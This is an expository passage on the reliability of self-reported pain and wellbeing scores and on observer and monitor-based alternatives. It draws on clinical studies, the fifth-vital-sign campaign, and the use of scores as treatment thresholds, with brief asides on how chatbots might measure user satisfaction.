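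The acceptable level also depends on the illness and on where the patient started. For chronic knee pain, it rose from 27 to 36 as the starting score increased, while for a sudden shoulder complaint it was between 17 and 24. Patients in both groups considered an improvement important only if they found the resulting state satisfactory. People therefore seem to judge how much they have improved partly by how they feel now, so a helper who asks whether they are better may instead learn whether they currently feel all right.

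### Satisfaction with life

A chatbot company is more likely to ask users how satisfied they are than how much pain they are in. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) tested broad questions like this on 229 employed women in Texas, in two sessions held on Thursdays two weeks apart. Each time, the women rated their satisfaction with their lives as a whole, then divided the previous day into episodes and rated their feelings in each. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for net affect (good feelings minus bad ones, weighted by how long they lasted), compared with 0.96 for household income.

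If the women's true satisfaction did not change over the two weeks and their errors were independent, 59% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between them and 41% is noise. Real changes in their lives would make the question look less reliable than it is. But earlier studies found correlations of only 0.40 to 0.66 when people answered such a question twice within an hour, which is too short a time for most people's lives to change much. Passing moods probably explain some of the noise. Krueger and Schkade cite research in which finding a dime before the survey affected how satisfied people said they were with their lives.

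Noise of this size can make useless help look effective. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, but some of their low answers are lower than their actual feelings. Suppose a chatbot user's answer is one SD below the average. With a reliability of 0.59, the best guess is that she is really 0.59 SD below it, so her next answer will on average be 0.41 SD higher even if the chatbot does nothing for her.

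Averaging removes much of the noise. A life satisfaction scale that combines five questions had test-retest correlations of 0.82 to 0.84 over a month or two in several studies, though 0.64 in another. When Krueger and Schkade averaged net affect across the women for each of 22 activities, the averages from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.96. Playing, relaxing and walking came near the top both times, and commuting and working near the bottom. Their data are good enough to show that these women disliked commuting on average, but much less useful for telling whether a particular commuter is having a bad week.

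Only about 1% of the stability in net affect came from the women doing similar things on the two days. The rest came mainly from lasting differences between them. A user who reports feeling good may therefore be someone who nearly always does, so it is more useful to compare her answers with her own earlier ones than with other people's. Net affect and life satisfaction correlated at only 0.31, or about 0.50 after correcting for noise. People who have pleasant days are often not the ones who are satisfied with their lives, and a system that improves one may do little for the other.

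### Whether scores can rank groups

A stable average can still mislead if the steps on the scale are unequal. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that survey answers can't establish which of two groups is happier on average without strong assumptions. To take the simplest case, suppose that 100 people in each of two towns say how happy they are.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 0, 1, 2 | Average if scored 0, 3, 4 |
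|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Town B | 10 | 80 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Both ways of scoring keep the answers in the right order, but the second treats the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" as three times the size of the next step. Town A is happier on the first scoring and Town B on the second, and nothing in the answers shows which scoring is correct.

People who give the same answer can also differ in how happy they are. Allowing for that, Bond and Lang show that on a three-answer scale, group A certainly ranks above group B in happiness only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. No pair of groups they compared met these conditions.

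Economists usually get around the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Rescaling happiness then can't reverse the ranking of two groups' averages if both curves have exactly the same spread, but they hardly ever do. If a person's happiness is h, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in her group, replacing h with e^(ch), where c is positive, keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the upper end of the scale. The group's average becomes e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), so a wider spread now raises it. If one group has a mean of 0.6 and an SD of 1, and the other has a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 1.2, the second group's average overtakes the first's once c passes about 0.45. At that point, the rescaled happiness is still much less skewed than American incomes. If the group with the lower mean has the narrower spread, stretching the lower end of the scale reverses the ranking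 instead.

In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) apply this to nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children, disability and national income, and find that all of them depend on such assumptions. They also test whether different groups turn their feelings into answers in the same way, and reject this wherever the data allow a test. The test assumes that feelings follow a bell curve or a skewed version of one. It can't be run on questions with only three possible answers, so a survey of that kind in which men report more happiness than women can't show whether the men are happier or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. The same doubt applies to the colonoscopy trial, where women reported more pain than men (4.0 against 3.3).

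Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, reply that most such reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it fairly evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in experiments that people's use of wellbeing scales departs only mildly from equal steps. They then re-ran 1,601 regressions from 72 economics papers. About 20% of the results could change sign under a plausible amount of unevenness, and about 60% could if the answers were treated only as a ranking.

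Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone are rarely enough to establish a ranking, but most published findings still hold once researchers account for what they know about how people answer. Comparisons of size are much less reliable. The income that would make up for losing a job can vary tenfold across the same plausible assumptions. People's reports are therefore better evidence of whether a treatment helps than of whether an hour of sleep is worth two points of pain.

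Kaiser and Lepinteur also describe checking whether a result has the same direction at every cut on the scale. If it does, no change in the size of the steps can reverse it. The two towns fail this check, because A has more people than B in both the lowest and the highest category. A hospital comparing two painkillers could check whether one leaves fewer patients above 0, above 1, and so on up to 9. If it does, unequal steps can't reverse the comparison, provided that differences among patients with the same score don't outweigh the differences between scores.

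The check also assumes that everybody uses the scale in the same way. Fabian et al. (2024) treat this as a separate assumption, and add another, that each person uses the scale in the same way over time. Researchers can try to avoid the problem of differences between people by comparing each person only with their own earlier answers. Kaiser (2026), in *Some comments on Benjamin et al*, a response to recent work on differing scale use, warns that this fails if people's use of the scale changes over time along with whatever the researcher is studying.

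### When the standard changes too

People's standards for judging their own state can change along with the state, which is called a response shift. A woman might score her knee pain at 7 before an operation and at 5 six months later. By then she is used to walking without a limp, and she compares herself with her neighbours instead of with her own worst days. She would now score the old pain at 9, so by her present standard she has improved by four points, but her recorded scores show an improvement of only two.

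A score can also improve when the feeling has not. A man whose pain never changes may stop expecting relief and gradually lower his rating from 7 to 4. An assistant that tracked his scores would conclude that it had helped him. Perhaps it did, if he minds the pain less, but he may just have changed what he means by 4, and the score is the same in both cases. Lowered standards may also explain why the French arthritis patients who began with the worst physical limitations were satisfied with a limitation score of 43 out of 100, compared with 20 for those who began with the mildest. Or the patients with the worst limitations may have been pleased to have improved so much.

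People's standards for rating their feelings can shift over time. One remedy is to ask them at the end how bad things were at the start, so that they apply the same standard to both. The rating of the start then relies on memory, which can be inaccurate.

### What patients remembered of a colonoscopy

The colonoscopy trial, in which half the patients had a milder ending added, allows a direct comparison between memories and reports made at the time. Redelmeier and colleagues had patients show how much the procedure hurt as it happened by moving a marker on a picture of a thermometer. The staff waited until the instrument was fully inserted before opening a sealed envelope that said whether to add the milder ending, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. Once the sedatives had worn off, patients rated their total discomfort and ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant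 experiences, such as an average visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu. Of those who had the usual procedure, 14% ranked it the worst of the eight, compared with 8% of those who had the milder ending.

The patients' memories were not bad in general. Their ratings afterwards correlated at 0.56 with their average pain during the procedure, 0.44 with the worst moment and 0.33 with the final minutes, but only 0.10 with the length of the procedure.

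Extra minutes of discomfort should add to the total pain, but the addition was too small to show up in the results. Pain averaged 3.5 out of 10 over 27.6 minutes in the longer procedure and 3.7 over 26.8 minutes in the usual one. Multiplying intensity by time gives totals of about 97 and 99, respectively. The procedures varied so much in length that up to three added minutes made little difference to the averages. The trial therefore did not measure how much extra pain patients went through to get the better memory.

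The doctors met the target based on what patients remembered. Patients' later judgments of the procedure predicted whether they came back for another colonoscopy, while their scores during it did not. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned over the following years, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad.

The milder ending itself had a less certain effect on returns. Among patients with few medical reasons to come back, 43% of those with the milder ending returned, against 32% of the rest. Among patients with more reasons, the figures were 72% and 71%. This pattern is plausible, since a better memory would matter most to people who were undecided, but it comes from a subgroup analysis and needs a second trial. Returning is also an imperfect sign of a good experience, because some patients did not need another examination.

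### Uses that survive

Self-reports are most reliable in large randomised trials. Random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of people who understate and overstate their feelings, so researchers don't need to know whether one patient's 6 equals another's, and averaging removes most of the random error. Randomisation doesn't correct for treatments that change how people answer, so a chatbot that makes users want to be nice to it could score well even if it doesn't make them feel better.

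A fall of two points or more in a patient's pain score over a few hours is reasonable evidence that she feels better, but poor evidence that she has had enough help. Even the first inference holds only if the consequences of reporting a low score haven't changed. The nurse can learn more about whether she has had enough help by asking her whether the pain is acceptable and whether she wants anything else for it. Her answers can also be wrong, but they bear more directly on what the nurse has to decide.

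Pain scores are much less useful for deciding which of two patients hurts more, or for stopping treatment at a score that suited other patients, though hospitals have done the latter. They are also weak evidence of how one person has changed over several years, because her standards may have changed too. A high score is still a good reason to ask her what she means by it.

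## Judging comfort without the person's report

Some people cannot tell anyone how much they hurt. A newborn cannot speak, a person with advanced dementia may not understand a numerical pain scale, and a patient under anaesthesia is meant to be unconscious. Their helpers have to judge from faces, movements and bodily signals. Other helpers could ask the patient but rely on their own impression instead. Researchers can check those impressions against the patient's own answers.

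### How professionals' estimates compare with patients'

Eighty studies published between 1990 and 2016, covering 20,496 patients, compared professionals' estimates of pain with the patients' own scores. Professionals underestimated pain in 62 of the studies and overestimated it in only one. Ten of the 11 most rigorous studies found underestimation. The gap tended to grow as pain got worse.

Random error in patients' scores would produce some of that growth, because the highest scores include some that overstate the pain. But it can't explain why professionals' ratings are lower on average across all patients.

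In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, emergency physicians rated the pain of 77 patients at 6.3 on average, while the patients rated it at 7.0. The physicians rated the pain lower than the patient did in 70% of cases and higher in 17%, so a fixed correction would not work here either. The difference matters most near the top of the scale. Physicians gave 26% of these patients a score of 8 or more, while 48% of the patients rated their own pain that high.

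Patients may account for part of the gap. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, which used videotaped assessments, mentions foot and ankle patients who reported more pain to the surgeon than to the nurse, perhaps to get treated sooner. But the physicians were also biased, tending to give lower scores to younger patients and to those whom triage staff had judged less urgent.

All these comparisons involve patients who could report their pain. Nobody can measure the same gap for a newborn.

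### Therapists' forecasts

In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) tested whether psychotherapists, who listen to their clients for an hour at a time, notice when therapy is failing. For three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, predicted after each session whether the client would leave therapy worse off than when it began. The therapists knew that about 8% of clients usually end therapy worse off, which would be 44 of the 550 clients in the study.

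The therapists predicted that three clients would get worse, and they were right about one. Forty clients did get worse, so the therapists missed 39. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) reports that the one correct prediction came from a trainee. The therapists had noticed that 16 clients were worse at a particular session than at the start, but they did not treat this as a warning about how therapy would end.

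The researchers compared these forecasts with alarms based on a questionnaire that clients fill in before each session. It has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and daily life, and an alarm goes off when a client's score is much worse than expected for someone who started at the same level. Reports differ on how many of the deteriorating clients the alarms identified. According to the original abstract, they identified every client who had deteriorated by the end of therapy, and 85% of them by the third session. Lambert gives the figure as 77% in *Presidential address* and as 36 of the 40 in his 2015 article. By any of these figures, the alarms caught far more of these clients than the therapists did.

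It also produced many false alarms. Across the group's studies, only about one in five clients who set off an alarm went on to deteriorate, and the system classified about 80% of all clients correctly. The therapists were right about 509 of their 550 clients, or 93%, but predicting that no client would get worse would have been right for 510. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the outcome is rare. By the formula for deciding whether to give another dose, acting on an alarm that is right one time in five is worthwhile if the benefit in a true case is more than four times the harm in a false one. Asking the client how therapy is going probably meets that condition.

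The comparison favoured the questionnaire, because the same questionnaire determined who had got worse. Lambert is also a partner in the company that sells it. Still, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2009), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, found that therapists' notes at another university's counselling centre often missed deterioration too. They examined notes from 70 sessions where the client's score beforehand was at least 14 points worse than at the start of therapy, on a 180-point scale. Therapists had recorded a deterioration in 15 of them and an improvement in two. Some of the changes in score may have been random error, and therapists don't write down everything they notice. But even when the score had worsened by 30 points or more since the previous session, therapists mentioned it in only 13 of 41 notes.

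One explanation is that the therapists lacked information. In the first study, they had not seen the questionnaire scores, and Lambert cites research in which clients deliberately hid their negative reactions during sessions. When clinicians and a computer model have the same information, the gap in accuracy can be small. Pontén, Flygare and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, asked clinicians to predict which adolescents would stop injuring themselves after an online treatment. The clinicians were right 63% of the time and the model 67%, a difference that chance could explain. The clinicians were still optimistic, expecting 98% of the patients to improve at least somewhat.

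Therapists can use the information when they get it. Lambert reports that in six pooled studies, among clients who had gone off track, 20% ended therapy worse than they began if the therapist received no alert, compared with 5.5% if the therapist received an alert and a set of tools for finding the problem. Averaged over all clients, the benefit of such feedback is small, about 0.15 SD, because most are improving anyway. Relying on impressions is also a risk for language models that infer satisfaction from what a user types.

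### Scoring pain from behaviour

When people can't fill in a questionnaire, nurses can at least observe them systematically. PAINAD, a common scale for advanced dementia, has five items, each scored from 0 to 2. According to *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults*, a total of 2 or more indicates probable pain, and a total of 1 is a warning sign. But the score on any item can also rise for reasons other than pain.

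| Item | What raises the score | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Laboured breathing | A chest infection |
| Negative vocalisation | Moaning or crying | Loneliness |
| Facial expression | Frowning or grimacing | Fear |
| Body language | Rigidity or guarding | Parkinson's disease |
| Consolability | Being hard to comfort | Not knowing where she is |

A woman who frowns because she can't find her husband, and settles when a nurse talks to her, could score 2 on the pain scale without being in pain. A nurse who followed the scale might give her a painkiller when she needed company.

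Intensive care staff use a similar scale, the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool, for patients who cannot speak because of a breathing tube. It has four items, each scored from 0 to 2: facial expression, body movements, muscle tension and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator. A relaxed face scores 0, a lowered brow 1, and a full grimace with the eyes tightly closed 2. If the patient has no tube, staff score the sounds she makes instead of her response to the ventilator.

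*Psychometric Properties of Pain Scales in Inpatient Settings*, a 2025 review, cites pooled results from 25 studies of this tool with 3,220 patients. The tool correctly identified 74.3% of patients in pain and 76.8% of those not in pain. If 30 of 100 patients were in pain, a nurse using it would identify about 22 of them, miss eight and wrongly flag 16 others. The reviewers had doubts about the quality of all 25 studies.

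Some intensive care patients can't speak but can nod or point, which makes a better test possible. *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients* (2026) describes a validation study that compared a monitor of bodily signals with the behavioural scale and with patients' own ratings, given on a picture of a thermometer with six faces. Such a study can show that grimacing accompanies reported pain in patients awake enough to point, but it can't show that the same is true of the patients who need the scale, those too ill or too heavily sedated to point.

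Another 2026 study, *The Critical Care Pain Observation Tool for Families (CPOT-Fam)*, compared relatives' scores with nurses' scores. The scores correlated at 0.42 while patients were resting and 0.74 during care procedures, though the second figure comes from only 12 pairs of scores. Pain behaviour is probably easier to recognise when something painful is happening. Even perfect agreement between relatives and nurses wouldn't show that their scores match what patients feel.

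Newborns can't report how they feel, so researchers must rely on other observers or on whether a painful procedure is under way. The evidence can be limited. For one version of the COMFORT scale, the 2025 review cites a single study of 57 children, ranging from premature babies to 18-year-olds. The scale had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 80%, but the reviewers judged the methods inadequate to show that the scale measures what it should.

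In *Physicians' and nurses' experience of using the Abbey Pain Scale (APS)*, staff caring for people with advanced cancer often felt that this six-item observer scale showed less pain than they could see. Some chose the higher number when they hesitated between two, and staff usually gave pain relief if they thought the patient was suffering, whatever the total score. This guards against undertreatment, but it also means the recorded scores partly reflect what staff had already decided to do.

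### Software that reads faces

PainChek, a phone app for people who can't reliably report pain, automates part of the same task. Its software checks for nine facial muscle movements associated with pain, and a carer then works through a checklist of 33 other signs, such as sounds and movements. Each sign that is present adds one point, so the software contributes at most nine of the 42 possible points, and the result depends mainly on what the carer notices.

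Nursing homes already use the app on a large scale. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* analysed 2.1 million assessments of 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, made over about five years. The staff who did the assessments had two hours of training on the app.

Researchers have validated the app mostly against other observers. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, had two people assess 103 American nursing home residents, one with the app and one with the Abbey scale, without seeing each other's results. The two assessments agreed in 93% of cases with no pain, 69% with mild pain, 75% with moderate pain and 83% with severe pain. Two of the study's five researchers work for PainChek. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (2025) compared the app with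 both the Abbey scale and PAINAD in patients with dementia.

These results show that the app could replace the older scales without changing many decisions, but not how often the app or the scales are right, because both would miss a resident who sits still and says nothing when she hurts. Much of the field has the same problem. Many of the validation studies listed in the 2025 review *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* compared one observer scale with another, and some had no comparison.

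Treatment can provide some independent evidence. If a resident stops moaning an hour after taking paracetamol, which doesn't usually make people drowsy, it is more likely that she was in pain. If she had taken morphine, her silence would be weaker evidence of pain, because morphine can also quiet someone who is frightened.

### Setting opioid doses from pulse and skin

An anaesthetist faces a similar problem during an operation. The patient's face is slack and drugs may have paralysed her muscles, so he usually judges her need for opioids from her heart rate and blood pressure. Newer monitors estimate nociception, the nervous system's response to harmful stimuli, which can occur even if the person feels nothing. One of them, the Nociception Level index, combines pulse and skin signals from a finger probe into a number from 0 to 100, where a higher number suggests a stronger response.

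Trials have produced two kinds of benefit. *Does nociception monitor-guided anesthesia affect opioid consumption?* describes a trial with 80 patients having abdominal surgery. In one group, anaesthetists adjusted remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, to keep the monitor's index between 10 and 25. They gave 28% less of the drug than anaesthetists who could not see the index. Pain and opioid use after the operation did not differ significantly, and there was a trend towards steadier blood pressure and heart rate.

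In *Reduced postoperative pain using Nociception Level-guided fentanyl dosing during sevoflurane anaesthesia*, a trial at two hospitals, anaesthetists guided by the same index gave about as much opioid as those without it, but their patients had less pain afterwards. The researchers attribute this to giving the drug when each patient's response was strongest. *Reduced postoperative pain in patients receiving nociception monitor guided analgesia* (Fuica, Krochek and colleagues, 2022) also found less pain, after major abdominal surgery. Both trials had ties to the monitor's manufacturer, through a speaker's fee in the first and an author's affiliation in the second.

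These results suggest that the index responds to something useful. They are better evidence than a correlation with another observer scale, because the patients could report their pain after they woke up. The 28% reduction also suggests that some patients receive more remifentanil than they need. Excess opioids can slow breathing and cause nausea after an operation, and may increase sensitivity to pain.

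Evidence for that last effect is mixed. *Excessive remifentanil during total intravenous anesthesia is associated with increased risk* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 635 patients who had robotic thyroid surgery. The 83 who received more than 0.2 micrograms of remifentanil per kilogram per minute had 1.3 times the risk of a pain score above 4 over the next 48 hours. But the difference appeared only after adjusting for painkillers given afterwards. Average pain scores were 3.8 for the high-dose group and 3.9 for the others.

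The increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%, and the researchers tried six ways of expressing the remifentanil dose, which makes a chance finding more likely. Anaesthetists may also have given more of the drug to patients whose bodies reacted strongly to surgery, and those patients might have hurt more anyway. Lee and colleagues also list five small randomised trials. Patients given more remifentanil needed more painkillers in two of them and had more areas of heightened sensitivity in a third, but there was no difference in the other two. If the effect is real, extra remifentanil would be harmful overtreatment, and the anaesthetist would see no sign of it during the operation.

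### Patients who respond and do not remember

The isolated forearm technique lets some anaesthetised patients respond to the anaesthetist. Before injecting the drug that paralyses the muscles, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm, which keeps the drug out of the forearm. The patient can still move that hand, and the anaesthetist asks her to squeeze. According to *General Anesthesia*, about 5% of patients respond immediately after the breathing tube goes in, and the share is higher among younger patients. Few patients who are conscious during anaesthesia can recall it afterwards.

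Counts based on memory are far lower. Sandhu and Dash (2009), in *Awareness During Anaesthesia*, give the usual figure of one or two patients per 1,000. *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness* found seven cases in the records of 647,009 general anaesthetics where staff had flagged a patient's recall. Per 100,000 patients, about 5,000 respond, 100 to 200 remember, and one has a memory that staff flag in the records.

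If a patient squeezes a hand when asked during surgery, this shows that she heard the request and could act on it, but not that she was in pain. The anaesthetist would have to ask about pain separately, for example by requesting a second squeeze if anything hurts. If she is in pain but later forgets it, asking her in the recovery room will not reveal it. The trials of nociception monitors have the same limitation, since they measured how much patients hurt after waking and not what, if anything, they felt during surgery.

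## Pain scores as treatment targets: observational studies

If doctors and nurses underestimate pain when they rely on their own impressions, one remedy is to make them ask every patient for a pain score and record it. American hospitals and clinics began doing this widely in the late 1990s. Advocates wanted the score to draw attention to neglected pain, but it also became a threshold for giving drugs and a way of judging hospitals.

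### The fifth vital sign

Staff routinely check four vital signs: temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. In the mid-1990s James Campbell, president of the American Pain Society, argued that patients would get better treatment if staff assessed pain "with the same zeal". A few hospitals had already started. Relias Media's *St. Luke's makes pain the fifth vital sign, cuts costs* describes one that in 1994 made pain scores a routine part of care after surgery. The hospital counted scores of 4 to 6 as acceptable and kept patients who scored higher in the recovery room until they reported less pain, so those patients could leave sooner by understating their pain.

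The Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US armed forces, adopted the idea of pain as a fifth vital sign in 1999. Its *Pain as the 5th Vital Sign Toolkit* (2000) instructed staff to ask patients for a score from 0 to 10 at most visits, and suggested that a score of 4 or higher should lead to a full assessment and prompt intervention. The toolkit also contained much of what critics later asked for. It warned that one patient might find a low score intolerable, while a high score might be the best that treatment could achieve for another. It told staff to ask each patient what score would be acceptable, meaning pain that did not distress them and let them sleep, eat and get on with their day.

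But only the score had a standard place in the electronic record, next to the pulse and temperature. The service had no standard form for the fuller assessment, which included the level of pain the patient had called tolerable. A manager could easily find patients without a score, but not patients whose pain was still above that level. The Veterans Health Administration's *VHA Directive 2003-021* (2003) made the fifth vital sign compulsory in all clinical settings.

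The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced pain standards in 2001. According to the American College of Surgeons (2019), the Commission listed the veterans' campaign as one example of how to meet them, then dropped the example in 2002 after people raised concerns. Hospitals still had to show inspectors that they were checking patients' pain. McCausland, Pellino and colleagues (2008) report that a 2005 accreditation survey found a significant deficit at the University of Wisconsin's hospital, which then had to improve how staff reassessed pain and recorded the result.

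Each of these bodies later changed its approach. The Veterans Health Administration's *VHA Directive 2009-053* (2009) put function and quality of life alongside pain control. The Joint Commission revised its hospital standards in January 2018 and extended the changes to outpatient care a year later (Joint Commission, *Pain assessment and management standards for ambulatory care*). *Cancer pain assessment and management* (Diernberger, Clausen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the new standards treat numerical scales alone as inadequate and stress how pain affects function, and that the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Family Physicians have also withdrawn their support for the campaign. The idea has persisted, though, and a 2024 interview study, *Inpatient pain assessment and decision-making in internal medicine and general surgery residents*, found that trainee doctors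 still struggled with pain as a vital sign and often looked to the other vital signs for something more objective.

### Satisfaction surveys and payment

Hospitals also had a financial reason to care about pain. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* explains that Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, adjusts each hospital's payments for inpatient care according to measures of quality, including a patient survey. The survey used to ask patients how often staff had controlled their pain well and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it. An editor's note to Baker's *Joint Commission Defends Hospital Pain Standards* describes a 2016 campaign to remove such questions on the ground that they rewarded hospitals for using opioids aggressively.

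By 2017, the pain questions put only about 0.06% of a hospital's Medicare inpatient payments directly at stake. The programme determined 2% of those payments, the survey made up a quarter of the hospital's result, and pain was one of eight survey topics. Managers may have pressed doctors for better ratings anyway, because Medicare publishes them. Medicare stopped counting the pain questions towards payment from the 2018 fiscal year. It replaced them with questions about how staff had talked to patients about pain, and dropped those too in October 2019.

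Patients can be pleased with care that did them little good. In 2012 Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined how satisfaction related to later outcomes among 51,946 American adults who had rated their doctors in a national survey. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter went on to have 8.8% higher health spending and 12% higher odds of hospital admission. Their risk of dying over the following years was also 26% higher, with a plausible range of 5% to 53%.

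Critics of satisfaction surveys have often cited the higher death rate among satisfied patients, but the study can't show that satisfying patients endangers them. Seriously ill people are more likely to die, and they may also come to value their doctors because they see them often. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic illness and self-rated health, but this probably removed only part of the effect of illness. The satisfaction questions also covered how well doctors listened and explained things, not whether they relieved pain. The study does give good reason not to treat high satisfaction as proof that care has helped.

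### What changed after staff began scoring pain

The veterans' toolkit included a suggested reply for patients who wanted to know why staff kept asking about their pain but never did anything about it. Some patients had reason to complain. Researchers at one veterans' medical centre compared 300 randomly chosen clinic visits from before the campaign with 300 from after it. Doctors recorded a pain assessment in 49.3% of visits before and 48.7% after, and examined the painful area in 26.3% before and 26.0% after. They prescribed a new painkiller in 8.7% of visits before and 11.0% after. That increase could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true increase of up to about seven percentage points.

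Of the 79 patients who scored 4 or more after the campaign began, 52% received no new treatment for pain at that visit, and 22% had no record of anyone attending to their pain. Similarly, *Does Screening for Pain Correspond to High Quality Care for Veterans?* looked at 140 veterans who scored 4 or more, with an average score of 6.7, and found that only 73% of their charts mentioned their pain.

Pozza, Azevedo and Castro Lopes (2021), in *Pain as the fifth vital sign*, object that the before-and-after study covered a single clinic. They cite several other studies in which fewer patients had moderate or severe pain after hospitals introduced scoring with training and audits. Both results are plausible, because recording a pain score relieves pain only if someone acts on it.

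A cancer hospital in Florida introduced a rule that required staff to treat pain according to the patient's score. Hector Vila and colleagues reported in 2005 that patients' satisfaction with their pain treatment rose from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5 after the change. Cases of oversedation from opioids also rose, from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 days of inpatient care.

In 94% of these cases, staff had recorded that the patient was becoming less alert before the reaction occurred. They had the evidence they needed to stop, but under the rule they focused on the pain score. This is harmful overtreatment, and a stopping rule that also included alertness would probably have prevented some of it. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, better reporting of reactions or other changes at the hospital may also have contributed to the increase. The extra cases were rare, and some patients presumably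 got relief they would not have had under the old system.

Doctors also seem to treat some pain scores as thresholds where no single rule requires it. Phan, Tomaszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the 0–10 Point Pain Scale on Adolescent Opioid Use*, analysed 31,355 visits by patients aged 11 to 21 to American emergency departments between 2008 and 2017. Opioid use rose from 8.8% at a score of 3 to 15.5% at 4, changed little between 4 and 6, then rose from 18.5% at 6 to 24.7% at 7. These two jumps match the conventional boundaries between mild, moderate and severe pain. There was another large jump from 31.0% at 9 to 41.7% at 10. If doctors used the score as one clue among many, opioid use should rise fairly smoothly with it.

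Patients with different scores also had different injuries, so the score can't fully explain each increase in the share who received an opioid. But even among patients with fractures, 59.8% of those who scored 9 received an opioid, compared with 82.2% of those who scored 10. A single point can matter a great deal to a patient who works out the likely consequences before choosing a number, as some of the surgical patients in the 2016 interview study did.

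### What patients with high scores want

A threshold of 4 makes sense only if most people above it need treatment. In *Postoperative pain assessment based on numeric ratings is not the same*, van Dijk, van Wijck and colleagues (2012) asked 10,434 Dutch patients on the day after surgery to describe their pain with a number and one of five phrases: "no pain", "little pain", "painful but bearable", "considerable pain" or "terrible pain". Of those who scored 4 to 6, 65% chose one of the first three phrases. Although 24% of all patients scored above 4, only 9% described their pain as considerable or terrible.

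The paper states that treating everybody who scores above 4 could overtreat 17% of patients, but that figure is a share of the patients with bearable pain. Of the roughly 2,500 patients who scored above 4, and so would be treated under this rule, about 1,600 (64%) had called their pain bearable. Treating everybody above 3 would raise that share to about 76%.

Bearable pain can still be worth treating, and nobody asked these patients whether they wanted more painkillers. *The Relation Between Patients' NRS Pain Scores and Their Desire for Additional Opioids* reports that most patients, when asked, wanted more opioids only at scores of 8 or higher. Ward nurses and anaesthetists matched numbers to phrases much as the patients did, but acute pain nurses, specialists who often train the other staff, thought "considerable pain" began at 5, while patients put it at 6. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest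 that these nurses knew the research on undertreated pain particularly well, which may have made them quicker to see it.

Patients who can't cough, breathe deeply or walk after an operation recover more slowly and are at greater risk of complications, so their ability to do these things matters as well as whether they accept their pain. In *Moving beyond pain scores*, Van Boekel, Vissers and colleagues (2017) therefore combined 9,082 patients' scores for pain on movement with the patients' opinions of whether the pain was acceptable and nurses' judgements of whether they could do what recovery required. On the first morning after abdominal surgery, for example, patients needed to be able to sit in a chair for half an hour.

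Among patients who scored 7 on the first day, about 47% found their pain acceptable, 33% could do all the required movements, and 22% met both conditions. So more than half of those who found a 7 acceptable could not do all the required movements. A nurse who gave no more pain relief because these patients were content would leave many of them undertreated. Low scores can be misleading too, since patients found the pain unacceptable in about 9% of the assessments with a score between 0 and 4.

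In the German and Austrian registry analysed by Komann and colleagues, 10.7% of patients wanted more treatment, but the share varied by ward, operation and sex. It ranged from 6.3% to 16.6% across the middle half of the 422 hospital wards. Among common operations, it was highest after caesarean sections, at 17.0%. Women were slightly less likely than comparable men to want more treatment, although in most studies they report higher pain. A rule based only on scores would therefore tend to give women more unwanted treatment than men. In the American emergency departments, young men with scores of 8 to 10 received opioids somewhat more often than young women with the same scores, 35% against 31%. The men may have wanted opioids more often, or doctors may have taken their pain more seriously.

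### A threshold applied to 23,163 records

When patients register at a cancer clinic in Maastricht, they report on a screen their average pain over the past week and whether it was acceptable. Willems, Kudrashou and colleagues analysed a year of these records in *Measuring pain in oncology outpatients* (2021). Patients rated their pain unacceptable in 2,153 records, with an average score of 6.5, and acceptable in 21,010, with an average of 1.6.

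The best cutoff was 3.5, which flags everyone who scores 4 or more. This rule identifies 88.5% of the 2,153 patients with unacceptable pain (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80.6% of the 21,010 others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags about 1,905 patients with unacceptable pain and about 4,076 others, so about two in three of the people flagged had not called their pain unacceptable.

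The false alarms outnumber the true ones because nearly ten times as many patients had acceptable pain as had unacceptable pain. If half the patients had unacceptable pain, the same rule would be right about 82% of those it flagged. A threshold that works well in a recovery room can therefore work badly in an outpatient clinic, even if patients in both places use the scale the same way.

A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the people who need attention:

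| Flag patients who score | Patients flagged | Pain unacceptable | Pain acceptable | Unacceptable pain missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 5,981 | 1,905 | 4,076 | 248 |
| 5 or more | 4,768 | 1,799 | 2,969 | 354 |
| 7 or more | 2,273 | 1,318 | 955 | 835 |

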